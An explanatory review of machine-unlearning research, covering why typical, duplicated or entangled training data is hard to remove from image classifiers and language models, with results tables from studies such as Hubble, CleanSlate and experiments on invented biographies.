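The paper doesn't report memorization scores for the selected images. The retraining results suggest that the scores would be close to zero, because the model classifies these images correctly whether or not it was trained on them. Several other results suggest that the images are typical and largely redundant.

Fan and colleagues trained models on only the images left after removing a worst-case set. These models did about as well on new images as models trained on a "coreset", a subset chosen because it is enough to train on. On CIFAR-100, removing the worst 5% or 10% gave better accuracy than training on everything. In a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, a large share of the worst-case set showed blonde women, a combination that is common in that dataset and easy to learn.

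They also ran the search on whole ImageNet classes, removing 90% of the images in each selected class. The search tended to select classes that are apparently easy to learn, mostly animals and insects. The result was less extreme, since the retrained model misclassified 46% of the removed images, compared with 73% for randomly chosen classes.

Worst-case sets selected with one network were also hard to remove from others, including VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have a different design. This suggests that the difficulty comes largely from the data. Such images aren't rare. On CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues found a set containing 34% of the training data that a model still classified perfectly after being retrained without it.

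### How the two findings fit together

As with the circles in the earlier example, a model retrained without a typical photograph of a car still gets it right, because it learned enough from other photographs of cars. Removing the photograph is therefore hard if success means that the model gets it wrong, but trivial if the model only has to match the retrained one.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which Fan and colleagues reversed the outer problem to find the "easiest" forget set, whose examples end up with the highest loss after unlearning. The tug-of-war (ToW) scores below compare the three kinds of set by how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one. They are calculated from the paper's average accuracies for sets of 10%.

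| | Worst-case set | Random set | "Easiest" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified by the retrained model | 0.0% | 5.3% | 43.2% |
| ToW, fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.997 | 0.947 | 0.562 |
| ToW, fine-tuning | 0.946 | 0.940 | 0.825 |
| ToW, SalUn | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.733 |

The "easiest" set was by far the hardest for all three methods to remove when measured against retraining. The retrained model got 43% of the set wrong, so many of the images had probably been memorized, but fine-tuning raised the error rate only to 29%. Fan and colleagues took this as a sign that current methods fail even on easy data. A simpler reading is that their search ranks examples in roughly the opposite order to the memorization score. The comparison is also limited because ToW uses only accuracy. SalUn's ToW score on the worst-case set was 0.984 despite a large gap in the attack result.

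They also suggest that retraining may not be the right definition of "exact" unlearning, since it can't unlearn the worst-case sets. *MUBox* (2025), a later evaluation framework, similarly found that retrained models were 3 percentage points more accurate on a worst-case forget set than in its ordinary test. It concluded that all methods fail to unlearn such data.

This conclusion seems wrong for a privacy request, because a model that never trained on someone's photograph can't have learned its correct answer from it. But someone who wants the model to stop recognising cars has a real complaint, because retraining without a few thousand typical car images won't achieve that.

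### The same effect in text

Exact removal can leave a language model's output unchanged too. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could reproduce exactly when given the first half, and found about 150,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained a new model from scratch.

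The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random selection of the completed passages and found near-duplicates of every one. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, removed about 31% of the training data. Even then, the retrained model completed about 1% of the passages, increasingly ones that follow a predictable pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular text.

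### Untraining and unlearning

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different problems. One is removing only the effect of particular training examples, which they call "untraining". The other is removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent, and they would reserve "unlearning" for this.

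Let $S$ be the forget set and $S^{\mathrm{full}}$ the set of all training examples that show the behaviour, including those in $S$. With $A$, $D$ and $U$ again standing for the training algorithm, the dataset and the removal algorithm, the two goals are

$$\text{untraining: } U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S)$$

$$\text{unlearning: } U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S^{\mathrm{full}})$$

where $\approx$ means that the two distributions of models are practically indistinguishable. The removal algorithm receives the same forget set in both cases. For unlearning, it has to generalize from these examples to others that it never receives. The two goals coincide if the forget set already contains every example of the behaviour.

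What untraining does to a model depends on two kinds of influence. Self-influence is the memorization score. Cross-influence is the same quantity measured on another example: how much more often models get example $j$ right when example $i$ was in their training data. Triantafillou and colleagues describe three outcomes:

- If the forget set has low self-influence and low cross-influence, the model should stay as it is.
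- With high self-influence and low cross-influence, the model should fail on the forget set but keep its other predictions.
- When both are high, the model should fail on the forget set and also get worse on other examples.

The worst-case images fall under the first outcome. In the third, correct removal makes the model somewhat worse on other data, because the retrained model would be worse on it too.

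The distinction also affects which tests make sense. A membership inference attack on the forget set can check untraining, but it can't show that a model has lost a dangerous ability, because the model may have learned it from other examples too. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data. When only some of the corrupted examples were provided, the task required unlearning in the new sense, and methods designed for untraining failed badly.

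One objection is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that these terms could describe either what goes into the method or what comes out. Removing a set of data points might change nothing, or it might remove a whole concept. Another objection is that each paper can state which problem it studies. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that agreeing on common terms would take a lot of coordination, but think it would make results easier to compare.

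A more serious difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that $S^{\mathrm{full}}$ may be impossible to specify. A few examples don't determine which concept they represent. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, draw on so many different examples that no natural subset produces them, so the definition gives no usable standard for these abilities.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also separate the two problems but name them differently. They propose reserving "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a specified forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and using names such as "suppression", "editing" or "refusal" for other goals. In their view, "forget this knowledge" is a policy choice about what a model may say, and the training data doesn't determine where the boundary should be. Most of the literature still uses "unlearning" for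 matching the retrained model.

### A phone number and a capital city

Suppose a person's private phone number appears on only one page in a language model's training data. Nothing else in the data helps to predict the digits, so a model retrained without the page could only guess them. If the original model can recite the number, it memorized it, and a removal method has to change the model. Removing the page's influence also removes the number in this case, because the page is its only source. If the number also appears in an online directory in the training data, a model retrained without the page could still learn it from the directory, so the removal request has to cover both.

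Suppose a publisher asks for the removal of an encyclopedia article stating that Paris is the capital of France. Thousands of other texts state or imply the same fact, so the model should still answer "Paris" after untraining, although untraining may have to remove unusual sentences that the model memorized from the article. A method that changed the answer to "Lyon" would have failed, even though a test that counts wrong answers as evidence of removal would give it a better score.

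Removing the fact itself is a different task. The reference model would have to train without any text that reveals the answer, and it's unclear how much text that includes. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten this fact should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. They defend using a retrained model as the reference even if it can still answer from other sources, because answering from data the developer is still allowed to use is correct behaviour. They say a developer who wants the model not to answer at all should call the goal non-disclosure and test for that.

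## Does repeated data resist removal?

Large training sets often contain the same text, image or fact many times, such as a phone number that also appears in a directory. Exact copies lower the memorization score towards zero. If a training set contains ten copies of a short poem, the poem can score as low as a typical photograph of a car, even though a language model trained on that set can recite every line.

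### Leaving out every copy

Suppose that 97% of models trained on all ten copies recite the poem, along with 96% of models trained on nine copies and none of those trained without it. The usual score is 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.01. If the comparison models train without any copy, the score is 0.97 − 0 = 0.97. With $C_x$ standing for the set of all copies of a text $x$ in the dataset $D$, the corrected score is

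$$\mathrm{mem}_{\mathrm{all}}(A, D, x) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f \text{ recites } x] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus C_x)}[f \text{ recites } x]$$

For a text that appears only once, this is the same as the usual score.

As with the phone number, the removal request has to cover every copy to test whether repetition makes removal harder. Otherwise, the method doesn't have to bring recitation down from 97% to zero.

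Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how misleading the usual score can be. They further trained GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, on question-and-answer pairs. Of these, 1,000 appeared once, and another 100 appeared alongside four near-copies, each with one random token of the answer changed. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of this data, and estimated the score as Feldman and Zhang had, but with loss instead of accuracy.

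Training on a pair lowered the average loss on it by 1.41 if the pair was unique and by only 0.50 if it had near-copies. Yet the model reproduced answers much more closely when they had near-copies. These answers averaged 0.36 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, while unique ones averaged 0.07. The drop in loss therefore ranked the texts in the wrong order for anyone worried about recitation. The ranking would probably have been even worse if every model had trained on all the near-copies instead of about half.

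*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes the same problem in C4, a large collection of web text. A filter had already removed about 3% of the examples as near-duplicates, but other near-duplicates were still easy to find among the low-scoring examples. Sorting web text by this score, as Zhao and colleagues sorted images, could therefore put some of the most repeated passages in the "easy" group.

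### Ten versions of an invented biography

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) directly tested whether facts repeated more often in training are harder to remove from a model. They invented 10,000 people, each with random details such as a birthday, birth city, university, major and employer. A program turned these details into a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from 50 templates, and wrote six questions with answers about the person.

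They then divided the people into four groups. Half formed the retain set, and the rest were split about equally into a high-count group, a low-count group and a group for measuring damage to other knowledge. People in the high-count group got ten biographies each instead of one. The program chose new templates for each biography, so the wording varied while the facts stayed the same.

Krishnan and colleagues trained four models with the GPT-2 design, from 20 million to 210 million parameters, on all the biographies but only the retain group's questions. The models learned to complete biographies almost perfectly and answered about 80% of the questions about people in the other groups, which they could only do by drawing on the biographies. They learned the high-count facts faster, but by the end of training they had learned all the groups' facts about equally well.

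The researchers then tried to remove one attribute, such as the employer, from either the high-count or the low-count group. They used gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know". The forget set contained only questions and answers. Ordinary training on the retain group's questions protected other knowledge. After 20 passes, they tested the model on both question answering and biography completion.

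After gradient ascent on the employer questions, the 20-million-parameter model's question-answering accuracy fell below 20% for both groups, but it still completed the high-count biographies about 20 points better than the others. By question answering alone, the two groups seemed equally easy to remove. SimNPO gave a similar result, and the high-count group was harder to remove at every model size. The gap between question answering and biography completion was also wider in larger models.

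Refusal training was the exception. Biography completion never fell below 98% for either group, so repetition made no difference. Krishnan and colleagues think the models simply memorized "I don't know", a phrase that hadn't appeared in training, as the response to these questions.

"Hard to remove" here means that more of the knowledge remained after the same amount of unlearning. This measure is close to the gap between the unlearned model and one retrained without the data, because the employers were random and a model that had never trained on someone's biography could only guess their employer. In the employer test, unlearning also reduced question-answering performance on unrelated people by about 25% and completion of their biographies by about 10%.

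One likely reason for the result is that accuracy has a ceiling. A model can answer correctly 99% of the time on each of two facts, yet give the correct answer a much larger lead over the alternatives for one fact than for the other. The same number of unlearning steps may then be enough to change the model's answer for only one of them.

The experiment has three limits. The models trained for 100 passes, so they saw even the low-count biographies many times, and the experiment compares common facts with facts ten times as common, not one exposure with ten. The high-count group also had more varied wording, so its facts may have survived because the model could express them in more ways, not because it had seen them more often. Finally, the forget set contained questions about the facts, not the biographies that had taught them to the models. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this unlearning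 rather than untraining, because the removal had to spread from the questions to other texts. Gradient ascent on the biographies might give a smaller difference between the high-count and low-count groups.

### Frequency or fame?

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on real facts with OLMo-7B, an open language model from 2024 whose training data anyone can search. They collected questions about countries' capitals and books' authors, plus a mixture of Wikipedia questions. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as "China" and "Beijing", appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the pretraining data. They used this count to sort the facts into high, medium and low groups. They then tried to remove either the high or the low group, using the medium group as the retain set. The table shows the median count in each group.

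| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 |
| Book authors | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 |
| Wikipedia questions | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 |

In one test, the model answered reworded questions. In the other, it judged whether a question and answer together were true or false. For the same loss of other abilities, accuracy on the reworded questions usually fell less for high-count facts than for low-count ones. Where it fell as far, the true-or-false score for the high-count facts stayed at 99% or more. Scores for the low-count facts fell further on both tests in every experiment.

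The pattern is consistent, but the facts differ in more than their counts. China and Beijing appear together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. Beijing is also linked to far more of what the model learned, including the Olympic Games, Chinese politics and phrases in which "Beijing" means the government. A model could work out the capital from these even if unlearning weakened the direct statement. Famous facts may therefore be hard to remove because so much else supports them, and the count may only be a sign of that support.

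The count is also an imperfect measure of fame because it depends on exact names. *Othello* was among the low-count books because its full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times. Errors like this probably make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is. The invented biographies avoid the problem of fame, so they are better evidence that repetition itself matters, even though the models were tiny.

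Benchmarks have begun to separate some of these causes. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a benchmark called DUAL, which covers how prominent a fact is and whether the model learned it in pretraining or fine-tuning.

### The Hubble models

Deciding at random how often each text appears separates frequency from fame more cleanly. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each "standard" model has a "perturbed" twin trained on the same data with extra texts inserted, including book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and questions from standard tests. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, but used only the extreme and middle counts for some smaller collections. They also deleted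 7,540 documents that already matched an inserted text, to keep the counts accurate.

Together, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. To check that the different kinds of text didn't affect each other, Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with the texts for just one of copyright, privacy or test contamination. These models behaved much like the one trained on all three kinds.

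Membership inference attacks on the larger model show that a text leaves a stronger trace the more often it is duplicated. The table gives the best result from four attacks, measured as the chance that an attack ranks a text from the training data above one that was never inserted. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
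| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When a text was inserted once, attacks found it almost impossible to distinguish from text the model had never trained on, so by this test there was very little to remove. With 64 copies, the attacks made almost no mistakes. Even before any unlearning method runs, then, how much the model differs from one retrained without the text depends heavily on the number of copies.

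Memorization also depends on the size of the corpus. At the same duplicate count, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion, on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. 256 copies in the larger corpus make up the same share of the data as about 51 in the smaller one. Predicting how hard a text is to remove from its duplicate count alone can therefore be misleading. Model size and timing matter too. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized texts at lower duplicate counts than the smaller models did, and models can forget texts that appear only early in training.

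Wei and colleagues expected the suite's models to memorize passages from popular books better, because other web pages discuss those books. When passages were repeated equally often, the 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference between popular and unpopular books, and the 8-billion-parameter model showed only a slight one. This weakens the case that fame explains the OLMo result only slightly, because reciting a passage depends on its exact words, while a model can learn the capital of China from thousands of different sentences.

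### Removing texts with 256 copies

Wei and colleagues also used the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens to test unlearning methods. They used half of the book passages and biographies that appeared 256 times as the forget set, and the other half as near neighbours that the model should keep. After unlearning, the model should match the standard model on the forget set and the perturbed model on everything else. The standard model is a good substitute for a retrained one because it was trained the same way but without any of the inserted texts.

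The experiments used three removal methods with a range of settings. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set while trying to preserve it on other text. Representation rerouting also changes the model's internal activity. SatImp raises the loss, giving some tokens more weight than others.

None of the methods reached the goal, though SatImp came closest. As they removed the target texts, they also made the model worse on the neighbours and on texts it had never trained on. The retain set in this first test was general text from Wikipedia, which might explain the damage to the neighbours. But when Wei and colleagues used the neighbours as the retain set, the overall pattern was the same, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

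These results show that removing heavily repeated texts causes collateral damage, but not whether it causes more damage than removing rarer ones, because every text in the forget set had 256 copies. Wei and colleagues fixed the count so that differences in repetition wouldn't distort the comparison between methods. Running the same test on texts with 4, 16 and 64 copies would be the most direct way to find out how the difficulty of removal depends on the count.

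### Exact copies and paraphrases

A model that trains on a sentence many times may learn mainly the string of words. If it trains on the same fact in different words, it is more likely to learn the fact in a form it can use elsewhere. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. At high repetition counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on exact copies at supplying a person's details from only their name.

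Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that facts learned from several paraphrases were easier to remove than facts learned from a single description. They fine-tuned three language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on facts about invented people. One dataset held 862 facts about 100 people, mostly family relationships and biographical details, and the other was based on TOFU. Each fact had a single description in one version of the training data and three paraphrases in another, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry."

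The researchers removed facts with two methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, measures how the weights changed, and moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. For each method, the forget set contained either the exact training text, one rewording of each fact, or several rewordings.

Wu and colleagues tracked how much of the target knowledge and how much of the other knowledge remained as unlearning became stronger, using wordings that the model hadn't seen. They summarized the trade-off as the area under the resulting curve, adjusted for each model's starting level. An area of 0.5 means that the method removes both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and a larger area means that it is more selective. In this experiment, "hard" therefore means that a given amount of forgetting removes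 more of the other knowledge.

Training on paraphrases seems to improve the trade-off only modestly. The trade-off was better or equal in 44 of 48 comparisons, but this count overstates the effect because half of the comparisons didn't adjust for starting level, and the models trained on paraphrases started with more knowledge. In one case, they gave an unseen wording of a fact an average probability of 0.68, compared with 0.47 after training on single descriptions. The four exceptions all came from the adjusted comparisons, where paraphrases raised the area by about 0.03 on average.

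This looks inconsistent with the invented biographies, where ten different wordings made facts harder to remove. But Krishnan and colleagues paraphrased only the facts they later tried to remove, while Wu and colleagues paraphrased every fact, including those the model was supposed to keep. Paraphrasing the facts to be kept may have made them more robust too, which would improve the trade-off even if the target facts took more steps to remove. Neither experiment compares ten exact copies with ten paraphrases of the same fact, which would be needed to separate the effect of repetition from that of wording.

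### Facts that share a paragraph

Wu and colleagues also tested facts that appear together, as in an encyclopedia article, by training the models on paragraphs that each covered everything about one person. When they tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts, most paragraphs contained both facts to remove and facts to keep. The area under the adjusted curve was mostly close to 0.5, so unlearning was barely selective. The area was between 0.58 and 0.60 on the TOFU-based dataset, where they removed all the facts about two authors.

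Two further tests supported the idea that shared paragraphs were the problem. When the forget set contained all the facts about 12 people instead of scattered facts about many, the area rose by 0.02 to 0.13. Wu and colleagues then went back to scattered facts but rewrote each paragraph as a list of sentences with one fact each, which raised the area by 0.09 to 0.14. A fact was easier to remove when it had its own sentence, even if the sentence next to it had to stay.

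Wu and colleagues suggest that, before training, developers identify facts that someone may later ask to remove and write them in separate sentences or passages. Deleting those facts before training might seem simpler, but they argue that people's preferences are hard to predict. One celebrity may want a model to forget their family details, while another is happy for it to keep them.

All of these models learned the facts by fine-tuning, which may make removal unusually easy. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in two models that handle both images and text. Fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first pass of unlearning, while pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. The paper suggests that invented facts are relatively isolated, whereas pretrained knowledge is connected to much else that the model learned. The benefits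 of paraphrasing and separating may not carry over to pretraining.

### When a request misses some copies

In the experiments described so far, the forget set covered the target as fully as the experimenters could manage. A real removal request can easily miss copies, and then even retraining doesn't help. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with two identical copies of a set of images. The images carried a visible pattern that the model learned to associate with one class. After full retraining without one of the copies, the model still responded to the pattern 99.6% of the time.

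Deleting most copies of a text may not help much. If a text appeared 256 times in Hubble's larger corpus, deleting 192 copies and retraining would still leave 64, and attacks detect texts with 64 copies almost perfectly.

Copies that use different words are harder to find. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes the "real" forget set, which contains the matching samples in the training data, from an "ideal" one that also includes every text with the same meaning. The difference can matter a lot when the training data includes translations. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on the same material in English, Chinese and Russian. Before unlearning, the model scored 97 on questions in both English and Chinese. Unlearning in English cut the English score by 93 points but the Chinese score by only 9. Unlearning in Chinese cut the Chinese score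 by 87 points and the English score by 10.

### Songs and books across the web

Copyright requests make the problem harder still, because a music publisher can name a song but can't list every page that quotes it. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark for studying how to turn such a request into a forget set. It covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025, plus 50 books.

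Researchers found that the text of a well-known song spreads far beyond lyrics websites. Lines from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python program, a newspaper report on a flash mob, an answer on a programming forum and a review of a sandwich. In one training dataset, five-word matches spread over at least 147 documents covered 94% of the song. Lyrics can also spread quickly. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on the last day of 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained some of its longer passages more than 10,000 times.

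"Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so about 20% of its words are in seven-word sequences that also appear in a collection that predates its release. Deleting every copy of the song would leave those lines in the training data. A model can also sometimes complete a text when no exact copy remains, as in the experiment on deleted web passages.

For each of six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Jha and colleagues picked 50 works that the model could partly reproduce. They divided the text into windows of 200 characters and gave the model the first half of each. A window counted as extractable if the model gave the correct second half a probability of at least 0.001. The goal was to make the windows from these 50 works unextractable while leaving other songs and books as they were. This is suppression rather than untraining, since the benchmark has no retrained model to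 compare against.

They built forget sets in four ways. Two used BM25, a standard keyword search, one on pretraining data and the other on the more selective "midtraining" data that comes later in training. A third searched the midtraining data for exact matches of any length. The last used the same windows as the test, which is impractical but shows what happens when the forget set includes all of the target text. The table gives the reduction in extractable windows for requested works and for other works, averaged over three models. UNDIAL, one of the three unlearning methods, trains the model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions.

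| Source of forget set | SimNPO, requested | SimNPO, other | UNDIAL, requested | UNDIAL, other | RMU, requested | RMU, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 10.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% | 83.5% | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| Keyword search, midtraining data | 6.8% | 20.1% | 92.9% | 86.5% | 37.4% | 48.2% |
| Exact matches, midtraining data | 7.9% | 20.6% | 84.5% | 79.0% | 34.8% | 44.3% |
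| Test windows | 100.0% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 84.1% | 67.5% | 66.1% |

SimNPO barely suppressed the requested works when it used forget sets built from searches, but suppressed them completely when it used the test windows. Copies missed by the searches can't fully explain this difference, because UNDIAL suppressed 85–98% of the requested windows using the same search results. The forget sets also differed in size, and larger ones led to more unlearning steps, so it's harder to tell how much the choice of text mattered.

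None of the combinations removed only the requested text. Those that suppressed most of it also suppressed most of the text from other songs and books. General abilities were less affected in some cases. With the test windows, SimNPO lowered the average score on six standard tests by 5.1 points, while UNDIAL left it almost unchanged.

Jha and colleagues suggest that songs and books share much of their supporting text, so removing one work affects others. The methods may also have taught the models to stop reciting text from any source. Either way, finding more copies wouldn't prevent the damage to other works, since the forget set that contained all the target windows did at least as much of it as most of the incomplete sets.

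## What happens when the data to remove resembles the data to keep?

Removing one group of songs from a language model also suppressed other songs, and removing biographies from the Hubble models damaged similar biographies that should have stayed. A possible cause is entanglement, where the model uses much of the same internal structure to represent the data to remove and the data to keep. For example, if a classifier uses fur texture to recognise both cats and dogs, weakening its response to fur affects how it recognises both.

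### How an update spreads to similar examples

Each example has a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss on that example fastest. Gradient ascent moves the weights a short way along the gradient of the forget set, and this also changes the loss on other data. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, start their analysis of this conflict from a standard approximation. For a small ascent step, it gives

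$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$$

Here $\Delta L_r$ is the change in loss on a retained example, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget example and the retained one. For gradients of a given length, the dot product $g_f \cdot g_r$ is largest when they point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

Take a model with only two weights and a forget example whose gradient is (1, 0). A step of 0.1 along this gradient raises the loss on the forget example by about 0.1. The same step has different effects on three retained examples:

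| Retained example | Gradient | Dot product | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | +0.08 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.06 |

Example A points in nearly the same direction as the forget example, so it receives most of the same damage. B does not change, and C improves.

An unlearning method can avoid some of the damage to A by changing direction. A step of the same length along (0.6, −0.8) leaves the loss on A unchanged but raises the loss on the forget example by only 0.06. If the loss on the forget example must rise by 0.08, a step of this length raises the loss on A by at least 0.028.

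Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose both gradients have length 1, the step can be no longer than $r$, and the loss on the forget set has to rise by at least $q$. Damage to the retained data is then unavoidable if

$$g_f \cdot g_r > \sqrt{1 - q^2/r^2}$$

With $r = 0.1$ and $q = 0.06$, the limit is 0.8, which is exactly where example A lies. If the two gradients are identical, any forgetting raises the loss on the retained data. The result covers a single small step, so a longer series of steps might still avoid the damage. Chen and colleagues' own method, HAMU, calculates the overlap at every step. When the two goals conflict, it moves along the forget gradient just far enough to meet the requirement and uses the rest of the step to lower the loss on the retained data.

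Examples with similar internal features tend to have overlapping gradients. In linear regression, an example's gradient is its list of features multiplied by the model's error on it and a constant. The gradient for the last layer of a deep network has much the same form, but uses features that the earlier layers computed. But if the model's errors on two similar examples have opposite signs, raising the loss on one can lower it on the other.

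In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyzed the use of gradient ascent to remove a single example from a linear regression. They calculated how much larger the squared error on a retained example is than it would be after retraining without the removed example. Averaged over the noise in the data, this extra error grows with the square of the overlap between the two examples' features, so half the overlap gives about a quarter of the extra error.

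They found a similar pattern in image classifiers. After they removed the digit 9 from a model of handwritten digits, accuracy fell most on the digits that the model represented most like a 9. They also used gradient ascent to remove half of the couch photographs from a CIFAR-100 model. Its accuracy was then 2.5 points below the retrained model's on new images of all kinds, 18.6 points below on new images of couches, and 33.1 points below on the couch photographs in the retain set.

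### The entanglement score

Zhao and colleagues tested entanglement in the same paper as memorization. They ran every training image through the original model and recorded its embedding, the list of numbers that the last layer uses to choose a class. Their entanglement score divides the spread within the two sets by the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}(\phi_i - \mu_R)^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}(\phi_j - \mu_S)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\big((\mu_R - \mu)^2 + (\mu_S - \mu)^2\big)}$$

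$R$ is the retain set, $S$ is the forget set, and $\phi_i$ is the embedding of image $i$. $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the average embeddings of the two sets, and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data. Each squared term is a squared distance. The score is higher when the embeddings within each set are more spread out and the averages of the two sets are closer together.

To build forget sets with different entanglement scores, Zhao and colleagues sorted the images by distance from $\mu$ and took 3,000 from each of three parts of the list. The most distant images formed the low-entanglement set. On CIFAR-10, the three sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. The table gives the tug-of-war (ToW) scores after unlearning, where 1 is a perfect match with retraining.

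| | CIFAR-10, low | CIFAR-10, medium | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, medium | CIFAR-100, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.878 | 0.852 | 0.773 |
| NegGrad | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 | 0.755 | 0.707 | 0.666 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 | 0.922 | 0.844 | 0.766 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.920 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.781 |
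| SalUn | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 | 0.835 | 0.704 | 0.678 |
| Random label | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 | 0.675 | 0.629 | 0.585 |

Every method did worse as the data to remove became more entangled with the data to keep. Performance also fell from low to high entanglement with two other methods and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

However, the scores with no unlearning fell too. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model classified 95% of the low-entanglement set correctly, but only 77% of the high-entanglement set. The original model classified both sets perfectly, so its accuracy had to fall further on the high-entanglement set to match the retrained model's. The images in that set were also more memorized, with an average memorization score of 0.39 compared with 0.08 for the low-entanglement set. The memorization effect may therefore explain some of the decline in the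 table.

If entanglement makes unlearning harder by spreading damage, collateral damage should rise with entanglement. It did on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on fresh images after NegGrad+ was 4.0 points below the retrained model's for the low-entanglement set, 5.4 for the medium set and 6.6 for the high set. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were 1.3, 5.6 and 2.2 points, so they did not rise steadily. The CIFAR-100 sets also may not have differed much, because a second measure of the distance between the forget and retain sets, maximum mean discrepancy, varied by less than 0.1% across the three levels.

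### Why relabelling does so badly

On CIFAR-10, the two relabelling methods had the lowest scores at every level of entanglement, and random label also came last on CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because wrong labels also affect the model's predictions on similar examples. If a method trains the model to call one photograph of a cat a "truck", the update affects features that other cat photographs share, so the model's predictions for retained cats with similar embeddings also shift towards "truck".

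The accuracies behind the scores only partly support this. On the most entangled CIFAR-10 set, SalUn kept almost perfect accuracy on the retain set and was 2.4 points below the retrained model on new images. It scored badly mainly because it over-forgot, classifying 41% of the forget set correctly, compared with 77% for the retrained model. It had also over-forgotten images with low memorization scores.

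Random label on CIFAR-100 is a clearer case of spreading damage. After it was used to remove the most entangled set, the model classified 77% of the forget set and 78% of the retain set correctly, while the retrained model got 70% and almost 100%, respectively. The method damaged both sets about equally and still removed too little of the forget set's influence. But relabelling isn't always the worst choice. SalUn, which also relabels, scored higher than NegGrad on the most entangled Tiny-ImageNet sets.

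Many relabelling methods also train on the retain set to repair the damage. Dolgova and Stich show, for a simple classifier, why this may not be enough. Training on the full retain set can restore the predictions that retraining would give for those examples. But the model can stay wrong on new examples with features that appear in the forget set and that the retain set doesn't cover.

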